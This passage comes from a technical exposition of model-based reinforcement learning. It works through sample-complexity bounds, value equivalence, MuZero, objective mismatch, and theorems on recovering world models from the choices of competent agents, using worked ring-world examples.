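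Errors can also compound faster than (1 − ε/2)^t implies if ε is only an average. One wrong prediction may put the planning world into a state unlike any in the record, where L's next prediction has a much larger error. The calculation above excludes this by assuming that ε holds for every pair.

### Learning only what the agent needs

The Hoeffding calculation counts tries per pair, but a robot has to reach each pair before it can try it. Kearns and Singh's E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit") was the first algorithm that provably handles this for general MDPs in polynomial time.

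In a state that it doesn't know well, E3 takes the action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough, it counts the state as known. It keeps a model of the known states only and treats everything else as a single state with no exit and no reward. Whenever it reaches a known state, it computes two plans in this partial model: one that collects as much reward as possible, and one that reaches unknown territory as quickly as possible. If the first plan is close to the best return available, E3 follows it. Otherwise it follows the second. (The simplest version takes the best available return as an input, and Kearns and Singh later remove this requirement.)

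At least one of the plans must be good. If the truly best policy mostly stays among the known states, the partial model contains a plan that is nearly as good. If that policy often leaves them, the agent can reach an unknown state with reasonable probability, and each visit adds to the record. Every state becomes known after a limited number of these visits, so exploration must end. It often ends much earlier, and E3 never builds a complete model.

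Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, achieved the same with a single plan. Their agent starts with a model in which every action leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces that entry with the frequencies it has observed. It always follows the best plan in its current model.

Because the untried entries are optimistic, the plan's predicted return is at least as high as the best achievable return. If the agent's actual return falls well short of the prediction, the shortfall must come from untried entries, since the rest of the model is accurate. So the agent either does nearly as well as possible or has a good chance of learning something new, and it doesn't need to know which.

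For example, suppose R-max plans 100 steps ahead and has found a room that gives a reward of 0.95 per step. An unexplored room lies 20 steps away, along a corridor that gives no reward. Even if that room gave the maximum reward of 1 per step, going there would average only 0.8 per step over the 100 steps. R-max therefore stays where it is, and L can remain completely wrong about the far room without reducing the agent's reward over those steps. The imaginary locked door, by contrast, did reduce the robot's reward, because that error was pessimistic.

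These agents have no protection against traps. R-max may well jump into a cellar it can't leave, because its model assigns the maximum reward to anything it hasn't tried. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider their results interesting mainly when every state can be reached from every other.

The guarantees are also far from practical. For the ring, the R-max formula requires about 4 billion tries of each move if the tolerance in the average reward is 0.1 and the best policy takes ten steps to get close to its long-run average. Kearns and Singh's requirement grows with the fourth power of the number of states. They proved that the numbers are polynomial, whereas earlier results for general MDPs guaranteed success only in the limit.

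### The minimax rate

Theorists get much sharper results when they assume the learner can sample from any state without first having to reach it. They give the learner a generative model, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) defines as an oracle that returns a random next state for any state-action pair the learner asks about. A simulator with a reset button is an example. Theorists then ask how many samples the learner needs.

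Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, answered it for estimating the value of the best policy. Let N be the number of pairs, and let τ be the tolerance in the value. The learner samples every pair equally often, counts, and plans with the result. It needs a total number of samples of the order of

N log(N/δ) / ((1−γ)³τ²).

They also proved that in the hardest environments no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. This makes it the minimax rate, the best possible worst-case guarantee.

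The machine example illustrates where the third power of 1/(1−γ) comes from. At γ = 0.99 and a failure rate of 0.01, estimating the machine's value to within 1 with 95% confidence takes about 240,000 tries. If the horizon is ten times as long, with γ = 0.999 and a failure rate of 0.001, the value is 100 times as sensitive to errors in the failure rate, which alone would multiply the number of tries by 10,000. But the variance of each try is only a tenth as large, so the number rises by a factor of 1,000, to about 240 million.

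Combining the simulation lemma with Hoeffding's inequality gives a fourth power, because that calculation assumes every step could be as uncertain as possible. Azar and colleagues instead use Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for variance. They show that the discounted variances of the steps add up to the variance of the total return, which is limited, so the steps can't all be highly uncertain.

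For short horizons, the better rate may not help. In the slippery ring with γ = 0.99, estimating values to within 1 takes about 280 million tries per pair by the cruder method and about 510 million with the constants in Azar and colleagues' theorem. At γ = 0.999, the cruder method takes 2.9 trillion tries per pair, compared with 0.5 trillion using the theorem's constants.

Long horizons are harder partly because the error is measured in total reward, which itself grows with the horizon. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult* (2020) instead normalizes the total reward and counts whole episodes. Jiang and Agarwal had conjectured in 2018 that even then the number of episodes must grow polynomially with the horizon. But *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an algorithm whose samples per state-action pair grow only in proportion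 to the horizon H. Since one episode contains H steps, the equivalent number of episodes doesn't grow with H. The sample bound does include a constant of 2^29, multiplied by the fifth power of the number of states.

In continuous environments there are infinitely many pairs, so a bound proportional to N is useless. Muehlebach and colleagues cover the possible dynamics with a finite grid of candidate models. A coarse grid leaves a permanent error that adds to the agent's regret on every step, while a fine grid gives the agent more candidates to tell apart. Their regret bound has one term for each of these effects, and the designer chooses the grid spacing to balance them.

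### Good plans from a distant model

An accurate estimate of the best value doesn't necessarily give a policy that achieves it. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) showed that estimating the model and then planning in it also finds a good policy at the minimax rate, if the tolerance isn't too loose. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) extended this to every tolerance, using slightly modified planners. One of them adds small random amounts to the rewards so that no two policies are nearly tied.

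They were particularly interested in the case where the learner has fewer samples than S has entries, so it can't estimate S accurately. For example, with a million states and ten actions, S has 10^13 entries. If γ = 0.9 and the tolerance is 1 out of 10, the minimax rate is 10^10 samples, or 1,000 for each state-action pair, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Suppose that one action leads to each of the million states with equal probability. A thousand samples include at most a thousand of these states, and L gives all the others a probability of 0. The L1 distance between L and S is then at least 1.998 out of a maximum of 2, so the simulation lemma guarantees nothing for L. But the planner uses these probabilities only to compute the average value of the next state, and a thousand random samples estimate that average well, however many states there are.

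This depends on the rewards being chosen without looking at the samples. If someone later rewards exactly the states that L leaves out, the agent will expect never to receive that reward from this action, although it would receive it at least 99.9% of the time.

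## Measuring the approximation by its effect on decisions

A model that is almost as far from S as possible can still lead to good plans, as in the example with a million states. This suggests defining ≈ by what the agent does with L. The simplest test is to run the planner on L, let the agent act, and accept L if the regret stays below a tolerance. If L wrongly included a locked door on a route that no sensible plan uses, that would not count as an error.

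But regret is a single number that is available only after the agent has acted, so it gives the learning system little information about which entries of L to correct. A condition on L itself would be more useful. The best-known condition compares the calculation that many planners carry out with L to the same calculation using S.

### The Bellman update

Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state. The Bellman update replaces the number at each state s with the expected reward of one step plus γ times the expected value of v afterwards:

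T_π v(s) = E[R + γ v(s′)].

Here π picks the action and S determines the next state s′. For example, suppose the robot in the plain ring always goes anticlockwise, γ is 0.9, and the trip ends at the charger in room 4. If we start with v = 0 everywhere, the updates give:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one update | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After two | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
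| After three | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

Further updates change nothing, and the last row contains the true values of the policy. Repeated updates approach these values from any starting function. A planner that doesn't know S does the same calculation with L.

### Value equivalence

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) argues that we should distinguish between models only by their results on the policies and functions we will use them with. It defines two models as value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if they give the same Bellman update T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

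Suppose that in L both moves from room 2 lead to room 1, although the clockwise move really leads to room 3. For this move, the L1 distance between L and S is 2, the maximum. The best achievable values are 1 in room 1, 0.9 in room 2 and 1 in room 3. If V contains only the function that gives these values, L is still value equivalent to S for every policy, because rooms 1 and 3 have the same value. A robot that plans with L also takes a shortest route to the charger from every room.

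L is no longer acceptable if V also includes the values of the policy "always clockwise", which are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. This is because the clockwise move from room 2 leads to a room worth 1 in reality but 0.81 in L.

We can calculate how quickly the set of acceptable models shrinks as we add functions. If the agent knows the rewards, an update depends on L only through the average of v over the predicted next rooms. Each of the eight state-action pairs has four probabilities that add up to 1, so L has 24 free numbers. If Π contains "always clockwise" and "always anticlockwise", each function that isn't a weighted sum of the earlier ones plus a constant fixes one more average for each pair. One such function leaves at most 16 free numbers, two leave at most 8, and three leave none, so L = S.

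With only "always clockwise" in Π, 12 numbers stay free however many functions we add, because the updates never use the anticlockwise entries. Adding random mixtures of the two policies changes nothing, since their updates are averages of updates that L already gets right. Grimm and colleagues prove this result in general and note that the set can become empty if the learner can't represent S.

### Closer to S but worse for planning

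The case where the learner can't represent S is also where value equivalence helps most. Grimm and colleagues give an example with three states, in which every arrival in state 1 earns a reward of 1. From states 2 and 3, every action leads to state 1. From state 1, the agent chooses between actions a and b. The learner can only produce models that give states 1 and 3 the same probability after such a choice:

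| Next state after leaving state 1 | Action a: 1, 2, 3 | Action b: 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum-likelihood model | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Value-based model | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

The maximum-likelihood model makes the observed transitions as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average Kullback–Leibler divergence. For action a, its L1 distance from S is 0.6, while the value-based model has an L1 distance of 1.0 and an infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence. But an agent that uses the maximum-likelihood model picks b and earns 0.625 per step in the long run, whereas one that uses the value-based model picks a and earns about 0.71.

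Grimm and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training in experiments. They trained models of limited capacity on a million transitions collected with random actions. The environments were a 68-state maze called Four Rooms, a 250-state ball-catching game, and cart-pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Over 30 runs, the value-based models generally led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity.

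In some of these experiments, V consisted of true value functions, calculated from the real dynamics, which gave the value-based models information the others lacked. That extra information can't fully explain their better results, because the value-based models also did better when V contained only functions of the kind the agent used to represent values.

### Proper value equivalence

Under this definition, the designer must choose V, and if V is large, L must equal S. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to choose V. A model is proper value equivalent for Π if every policy in Π has the same value in the model as in the environment, from every state. The original condition becomes this one if we compare the results of infinitely many updates instead of one.

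If L meets this condition for all deterministic policies, the best policy in L is also best in the environment. This follows because each deterministic policy has the same value in both, so their ranking is the same, and some deterministic policy is always optimal. If the condition leaves out even one deterministic policy, the guarantee can fail, because that policy may be the only optimal one and its value in L may be too low.

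Many models can meet the condition, even when Π contains every policy. In a 104-state version of Four Rooms, Grimm and colleagues varied how many updates the criterion compared and trained 120 randomly initialized models for each number. When the criterion compared more updates, the trained models differed more from each other, and more of them supported optimal planning. In one proper value equivalent model, the agent often moved diagonally, which the real maze doesn't allow, but these errors balanced out in the values.

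### A screen with random pictures

Suppose we add a screen to the ring. At every step it shows one of 1,000 pictures, chosen at random with equal probability. The pictures never affect the robot's moves or rewards. If the state includes the picture, there are 4,000 states and 8,000 state-action pairs, so S has 32 million entries.

Suppose L has all the moves right but always predicts picture 1. The picture on the screen makes no difference to the robot, but L's L1 distance from S is 1.998 out of 2 for every pair, so any reasonable distance-based criterion rejects L. To learn the pictures well enough to bring the expected L1 distance for one pair down to 0.02, a counting learner needs about 1.6 million observations. Unless it is built to treat the pictures as independent of everything else, it needs that many for each pair, or about 13 billion in total.

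L also fails ordinary value equivalence if V contains every function, because V then includes the function that is 1 when the screen shows picture 1 and 0 otherwise, and L gets its average wrong. But this function isn't the value of any policy, so proper value equivalence doesn't require L to get its average right. For policies that ignore the screen, values depend only on the room, and L gets them all right. Grimm and colleagues prove that whenever part of the state has no effect on the values of the policies in Π, a model can give that part any dynamics and still be properly value equivalent.

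Whether L meets the condition depends on which policies Π contains. One policy goes clockwise when picture 1 is showing and anticlockwise otherwise. From room 2 with picture 2 showing, it is worth about 0.9 in reality but 0.73 in L, where picture 1 appears after the first move and the robot turns back. L therefore fails the condition if Π contains all deterministic policies, as the guarantee of optimal planning requires. Planning with L is still optimal, because the best action never depends on the picture, so the condition is sufficient for good decisions but not necessary.

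Real images cause a similar problem for a model with limited capacity. *Reinforcement Learning* explains that such a model may learn to predict the background instead of a small moving object that the agent needs to track, because the background covers more pixels and predicting it reduces the average error more.

### MuZero

MuZero, a program published in 2020 by Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games at a very high level using a model of this type. Its predecessor AlphaZero planned with the true rules. MuZero learns a model with three parts:

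1. A representation function turns the current observation into a list of numbers, the latent state.
2. A dynamics function takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state.
3. A prediction function takes a latent state and estimates its value and the probability of choosing each action there. These probabilities are the policy prior.

MuZero chooses an action by searching through possible futures in the model, guided by the policy prior. During training, it runs the model for a few steps along a recorded sequence of actions and compares three predictions with targets. The predicted rewards should match the rewards it received, the predicted policy the choices of its search, and the predicted values the later rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the transitions themselves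 have no target. A latent state therefore doesn't have to resemble anything the agent will observe.

Grimm and colleagues connected this training to proper value equivalence. They simplified MuZero's loss, the error that training minimizes, and assumed that errors in the value estimates are spread fairly evenly over the states. They then proved that a constant multiple of the loss is at least as large as the squared error in proper value equivalence for the policy that MuZero is currently following. Reducing the loss to zero would therefore make the model correct for that policy, but the guarantee of optimal planning requires a model that is correct for all deterministic policies.

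To widen Π, they stored MuZero's earlier policies and value estimates and trained the model to predict those values too. They tested this on 57 Atari games, with three runs per game. The final score was higher in 32 games, lower in 21 and equal in 4. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and there were both large gains and large losses. In Road Runner the average score rose from about 152,000 to 572,000, while in Wizard of Wor it fell from about 79,000 to 54,000.

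### Objective mismatch

Most other model-based agents train L to predict the next state and then use it to collect reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the problem that these two objectives differ. Lambert and colleagues compared the likelihood that models assigned to real transitions with the reward that agents earned by planning with those models, using 1,000 models of cart-pole and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. Agents tended to earn more reward when their models assigned higher likelihood to transitions from expert behaviour, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on transitions from the whole state space.

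"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" describes an experiment that deliberately damaged a cart-pole model. A controller using the original model earned a reward of 176. The experiment then adjusted the model's last layer, which held about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. Accurate one-step predictions therefore don't guarantee good control. Because the experiment searched for a harmful change, it doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces one.

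Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, describe two ways the mismatch can arise without sabotage. A planner may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, just as an agent overrates a machine it believes never breaks down. It may also act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. To address this, they train the model and the policy together on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected return. Lambert and colleagues instead gave more weight to transitions near an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance.

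More recent tests also suggest, with some caveats, that total error is a poor guide. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) compared 55 world models, most of them variants with controlled amounts of error. Planning success had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with total prediction error, but −0.84 with error weighted by its relevance to decisions. (A correlation of −1 would mean that a smaller error always goes with more success.) Two models whose total errors differed by 1% had success rates 60 percentage points apart. However, weighting errors by relevance is easier in an experiment that controls them than in a new environment where nobody knows yet which errors matter.

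*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of a model called LeWorldModel, whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. The more accurate versions planned better when the goal was near, but when it was further away, the two most accurate versions did worse than random actions. The versions also differed in how much history they used, so a comparison of only three models doesn't show that accuracy was irrelevant. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026), a change to the training data improved an offline measure of the model on three tasks, but the experiment couldn't establish whether the change helped the agent succeed.

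### New policies and new rewards

Value-based criteria avoid this mismatch by testing what the planner uses. But L may be right only for the policies and rewards in the test, and agents often plan in order to find a policy they haven't tried.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the total reward that MuZero's learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually earned. The study used 80 agents on cart-pole, a Moon-landing game and the Atari game Breakout. For the agent's own policy, the predictions were nearly perfect over short horizons but got worse over longer ones, even within the five or ten steps used in training. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error. In cart-pole and the landing game, models from early in training were also bad at evaluating the better policies that the same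 agents learned later.

He and colleagues then removed the policy prior, so that the search treated all actions alike and used only the model to estimate what would follow. This worked to some extent on cart-pole, though much less well than searching with the true rules, and failed completely on the other two games. The prior normally steers the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate, so it partly hides the model's errors.

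This is evidence about MuZero's training more than about the definition of value equivalence, because the model didn't meet the definition even for its own policy. He and colleagues warn against applying their results to other algorithms, especially those that add training targets. But the results suggest that a small Π is a weak basis for planning, because L can be unreliable for exactly the policies that would be improvements.

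Changing the reward can be even more damaging. In one of their proofs, Grimm and colleagues use a model they call a "false ring". Suppose the robot can only move clockwise and earns a reward of 1 each time it leaves room 4. In the false ring, the robot never moves and earns a steady reward of between 0.21 and 0.29 per step, depending on its room. With the right rewards, every room has exactly the same value as in the real ring, so the model is proper value equivalent to the real ring.

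Now suppose the real reward is for leaving room 2 instead, and the designer puts this new reward into the model but keeps its transitions:

| Value with γ = 0.9 | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old reward, real ring | 2.12 | 2.36 | 2.62 | 2.91 |
| Old reward, false ring | 2.12 | 2.36 | 2.62 | 2.91 |
| New reward, real ring | 2.62 | 2.91 | 2.12 | 2.36 |
| New reward, false ring | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

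The learned transitions were wrong from the start, but the old rewards compensated for the errors. An agent that learned a distance-based model could have replanned. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly considers objective mismatch often tolerable when an agent has a single task but critical to address when the environment changes.

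### Widening the set of tasks

The obvious reply is to test L on more tasks. Suppose the designer supplies the rewards, so that L can't compensate for wrong transitions with invented ones. The designer then uses four tasks, each of which rewards arrival in one of the four rooms, and requires the right values for "always clockwise" and "always anticlockwise" in each task. With γ = 0, the value of going clockwise from room 1 in the task for room 2 is simply S(2, 1, clockwise). The four tasks and two policies therefore determine all 32 entries, and L must equal S. Some algebra shows that this is true for any γ below 1. (A separate group of results starts from an agent's competence at many goals and infers that it must have a model.)

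The designer can also stop earlier. If the robot's future tasks will involve only rooms, the four tasks are also enough in the building with the screen, and L can still ignore the pictures as long as the policies ignore them too. If someone might later reward the robot for finding a certain picture, the set has to include such tasks, and L has to predict how often each picture appears.

A wider set therefore makes L useful for more purposes but requires more data and a larger model. If the learner can't represent S, adding tasks can also make L worse for the original one. In the three-state example, the value-based model led to the right action because it gave up accuracy about states 2 and 3. If new tasks rewarded arrival in those states, the learner would have to give up some accuracy about state 1. Grimm and colleagues describe maximum likelihood as a compromise across all policies and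 all functions, so a designer who keeps adding tasks eventually faces much the same compromise.

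## What an agent's success shows about what it has learned

An agent's regret on a single task is weak evidence about its model, because an error such as an imaginary locked door may increase regret only when the task changes. Another way to define ≈ is therefore to accept what an agent has learned if its regret is small on every task in a large and varied set. A tester can apply this criterion without looking inside the agent, so it also works for model-free agents, which have no explicit L.

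The simulation lemma shows that a small statistical error in L keeps regret small. To infer anything about S from the new criterion, we need the converse, that an agent with small regret on many tasks must have learned S approximately. An early attempt is the "good regulator theorem" of Conant and Ashby (1970). It shows, under strong assumptions, only that the controller's policy is deterministic, but people often cite it as proof that every good controller of a system must contain a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out this discrepancy in *General agents contain world models*, noting that a controller that always takes the same action would also count as a "model", and they prove a more informative theorem.

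### Goals of depth n

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which S never changes and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal as an input, and chooses its actions without randomizing. These are nearly the same conditions that exact learning needs, and they exclude traps such as the cellar.

In the simplest goals, the agent must bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A tester can put several of these goals in a sequence to be achieved in order, and can offer several sequences as alternatives, any one of which is enough. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. For example, "reach room 2, then room 4, then room 1" has depth 3.

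An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. (This δ is unrelated to the confidence level in PAC learning.) With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that the best policy achieves 80% of the time. The failure rate is therefore a kind of regret, measured as a fraction of the best possible chance of success.

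Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent can compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1−P)/((n−1)(1−δ))).

### Finding where the agent switches

The proof is a procedure for getting the estimate. Suppose we want to know the probability that a clockwise move from room 1 of the slippery ring reaches room 2. The robot starts in room 3, and we offer it two ways to succeed:

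- Move clockwise first. Then, in the next 50 clockwise moves from room 1, reach room 2 at most k times.
- Move anticlockwise first. Then, in the next 50 clockwise moves from room 1, reach room 2 more than k times.

Each of the 50 tries takes two sub-goals, one for making the move and one for its result. The first move adds one more, for a depth of 101. That first move commits the robot to one option, so we can tell which option it chose from that move alone. Afterwards, the robot has no influence over how many of the 50 tries succeed.

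The true probability is 0.8, so the options have these chances:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.289 | 0.711 |
| 39 | 0.416 | 0.584 |
| 40 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| 41 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

As we raise k from 0, an optimal robot picks "more than k" up to k = 39 and switches to "at most k" at k = 40. We divide 40 by 50 and get P̂ = 0.8. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because switching one step early would give it only 71% of the best chance, and switching one step late only 80%. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch anywhere from k = 39 to k = 41, so the estimate would lie between 0.78 and 0.82.

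The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Let N be the number of tries. At the switching point k*, the outcomes "k* or fewer" and "k* or more" must each have a probability of at least (1−δ)/(2−δ), or 0.47 for δ = 0.1. By Chebyshev's inequality, k* is then within 1/√(1−δ) standard deviations of the average number of successes, N × P. The standard deviation is √(NP(1−P)). Dividing by N and substituting N = (n−1)/2 gives the bound in the theorem.

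If we halve the range of k with each question, we need about six questions to find one probability, and about 190 to find all 32 entries of the ring. The robot doesn't have to carry out any of the plans, since we only ask which first move it would make.

### What the bound guarantees

With δ = 0.1, the bound gives these maximum errors:

| P | n = 101 | n = 1,001 | n = 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.024 | 0.0075 |
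| 0.8 | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.0060 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.0047 | 0.0015 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the error bound takes goals about four times as deep. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9) on goals of depth 901 gets the same error bound as one that achieves nine tenths (δ = 0.1) on goals of depth 101.

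For P = 0.01 and n = 101, the possible error is larger than the probability itself. Suppose a clockwise move from room 1 has a 1% chance of skidding on to room 3. The chance of no skid in 50 tries is 0.61, so even an optimal robot picks "at most 0 skids", and we estimate the probability as 0. We would also estimate 0 for any other probability below about 1.4%. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with a limited horizon may not need to know some rare transitions, although ignoring a 1% chance of breakdown can halve the value of a plan.

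This conclusion depends on which goals the agent has to achieve. Suppose the robot must choose between one skid from room 1, with probability 0.01, and three failed moves in a row from room 2, with probability 0.008. A robot that treats skids as impossible will choose the failed moves, and its chance of success will be only 80% of the best available. So if its failure rate is at most 0.1 on every goal up to depth 101, it must have learned more about skids than the theorem guarantees.

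The last row of the table shows that the procedure recovers probabilities of 0 and 1 exactly at a finite depth. In the plain ring, it would return all of S. But the tester wouldn't know that the result was exact, because an estimate of 0 after 50 tries also fits any true probability up to about 1.5%. For probabilities between 0 and 1, the estimate can take only 51 values at this depth, so it is usually at least slightly wrong. Recovering a noisy S exactly therefore requires the depth to grow without limit, just as the counting learner needs unlimited tries.

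### One-step goals and single rewards

The theorem gives no useful information about agents that achieve only goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues show with a second theorem that a better proof could not change this, because when every goal concerns only the next state, even an optimal agent's choices put no limits on any individual transition probability.

For example, a robot in room 1 that wants to be in room 2 at the next step should go clockwise whether that move succeeds 80% or 10% of the time, as long as the other direction is no better. To act optimally, it needs to know only which action is most likely to reach the desired states. One-step tasks did determine all of S under value equivalence, but there the tester compared numerical values, whereas here the tester sees only the agent's choices.

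A choice still carries some information. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much we learn about S from a policy that is optimal for one known reward function. If we initially consider all transition functions equally likely, we learn exactly n log₂ m bits, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. In the ring, that is 4 bits.

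There are 2⁴ = 16 deterministic policies that pick one action for each room. Swapping the effects of the two actions in a room turns every environment where one policy is optimal into one where another policy is optimal. By this symmetry, each policy is optimal in the same share of the possible environments, so learning which one is optimal rules out 15/16 of those environments. The result holds for discounted, finite-horizon and average reward, as long as the reward depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state. It even holds for an agent that looks only one step ahead, if it might start in any state. So a one-step agent's policy contains information about S in the form of comparisons between actions.

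Four bits is very little, since S has 24 free numbers in the ring and stating even one arbitrary real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. An agent can therefore behave optimally for one reward while knowing almost nothing about most of S. The calculation also treats every S as equally likely, which gives no weight to environments with exact structure. In the plain ring, both directions from room 2 are equally good, so there is no unique optimal policy to observe. Harwood and colleagues leave nearly optimal policies to future work.

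### An experiment with agents that break the assumptions

No realistic agent has a low failure rate on every goal up to a large depth, so Richens and colleagues tested whether the extraction still works when the failure rate is low only on average. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each state-action pair had at most 5 possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, with 10 agents for each amount of training. They queried the agents with simpler goals, which offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures.

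The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities:

| Training steps | Depth setting 10 | Depth setting 100 | Depth setting 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

For every amount of training and every goal depth, the agents had a failure rate (δ) of 1 on some goals. The theorem guarantees nothing in that case, because its bound becomes infinite as δ approaches 1. But the average error still fell at roughly the predicted rate as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

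Most of the remaining error probably came from what the agents had learned. With 10,000 steps and 100 state-action pairs, an agent sees each pair about 100 times. If it estimates an outcome's probability by counting, and the true probability is 0.2, the typical error is about 0.03. With 500 steps, the typical error is about 0.13. Both are close to the errors in the last column, so the extraction seems to have added little error. This would also explain why deeper goals hardly helped with the agents that had the least training.

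The agents in this experiment were model-based, although the extraction procedure had no access to their models. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the procedure recovers that model, whether or not it matches the environment. The experiment therefore shows that a tester can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one, but it doesn't test whether a model-free agent contains one.

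### How unusual are the goals?

The proof relies on an agent that is good at a strange type of task, such as judging whether 39 or 40 successes in 50 tries is more likely. A robot that can find the charger from anywhere, avoid obstacles and recover from slips may still be unable to do this. Harwood and colleagues call this class of goals unnatural, which is one reason they chose to study ordinary rewards.

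*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) reduces the number of goals the proof needs. In the original proof, the two options together list every possible order of successes and failures, about 10¹⁵ sequences for 50 tries. Cifuentes shows that two sequences per goal are enough, one with only successes and one with only failures. The error then shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than the original 1/√n. For agents that aren't optimal, the proof requires a failure rate below 1/2.

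In the slippery ring, for example, 50 successes in a row have a probability of about 1 in 70,000. This is less likely than six failures in a row but more likely than seven. An optimal agent's choices between these options therefore show that the move's failure rate is between 0.184 and 0.201.

These goals are simpler to state but no more natural. If the robot wrongly preferred 50 successes to six failures, its chance of success would fall by only 1 in 20,000, yet its failure rate on this goal would be 78%. An agent has little reason to learn such distinctions from experience, because it would almost never succeed either way.

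Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that randomize. Their failure rate must be below 1/2, because an agent that chooses between two options by flipping a fair coin always gets at least half of the best chance without knowing anything about S. For P = 0.5, 50 tries and δ = 0.1, the guaranteed bound on the error rises from 0.075 to 0.12.

A further extension, to agents that don't observe the full state, is harder to interpret. Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve them without knowing that it has. If the robot can't tell the rooms apart and moves at random, it will still eventually go clockwise from room 1 fifty times, and the number of successes will be as high as for a robot that can see where it is. Moving at random is optimal after the first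 move, so the only skill the goal requires is choosing the better option at the start.

The robot needs to know P to make that choice, but it may have no way to learn it. If the camera shows only the colour of a room, the robot cannot tell the ring of four rooms from a ring of two, however much it records. The theorem is still true, but such a robot could meet its premise only by luck or with knowledge from another source.

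If the goals referred to the robot's observations, the robot could be optimal with the two-room model. Nobody has yet worked out in general which transitions a tester could recover in that case. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, since moving at random would no longer be optimal.

### What the agent has to remember

In the results so far, the agent faces one environment and the tester tells it the goal. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that could be in any of several environments and isn't told which. It has to learn from experience which one it is in and remember the answer.

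Suppose an agent is nearly optimal in two environments that share a state, but the best action in that state differs between them. The agent must then usually take different actions there in the two environments. Its action depends only on its memory and its goal, so its memory must usually differ between them.

Yamin and colleagues derive from this a lower bound on the total variation distance between the two distributions of memory states. For example, suppose the agent always reaches the shared state after five steps, γ is 0.9, and a wrong action there loses at least 0.5 in value. If the agent is within 0.01 of the best value in each environment, the distance is at least 0.93 out of a maximum of 1.

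They tested this in a small maze called ForkWorld. A corridor forks into an upper and a lower arm, and in one of the maze's two versions the up and down controls are swapped. The agent knows which arm to reach but not which version it is in. An agent that always commits to one arm would succeed half the time. Over eight training runs, agents without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, apparently because the contradictory lessons from the two versions kept them from settling on any choice. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time, and a memoryless agent succeeded every time when it was told which version it was in.

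When the agents first reached the fork, a simple classifier couldn't tell from their internal state which version they were in, because nothing in the corridor reveals it. After the agents had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time for agents with memory and 50% of the time for those without.

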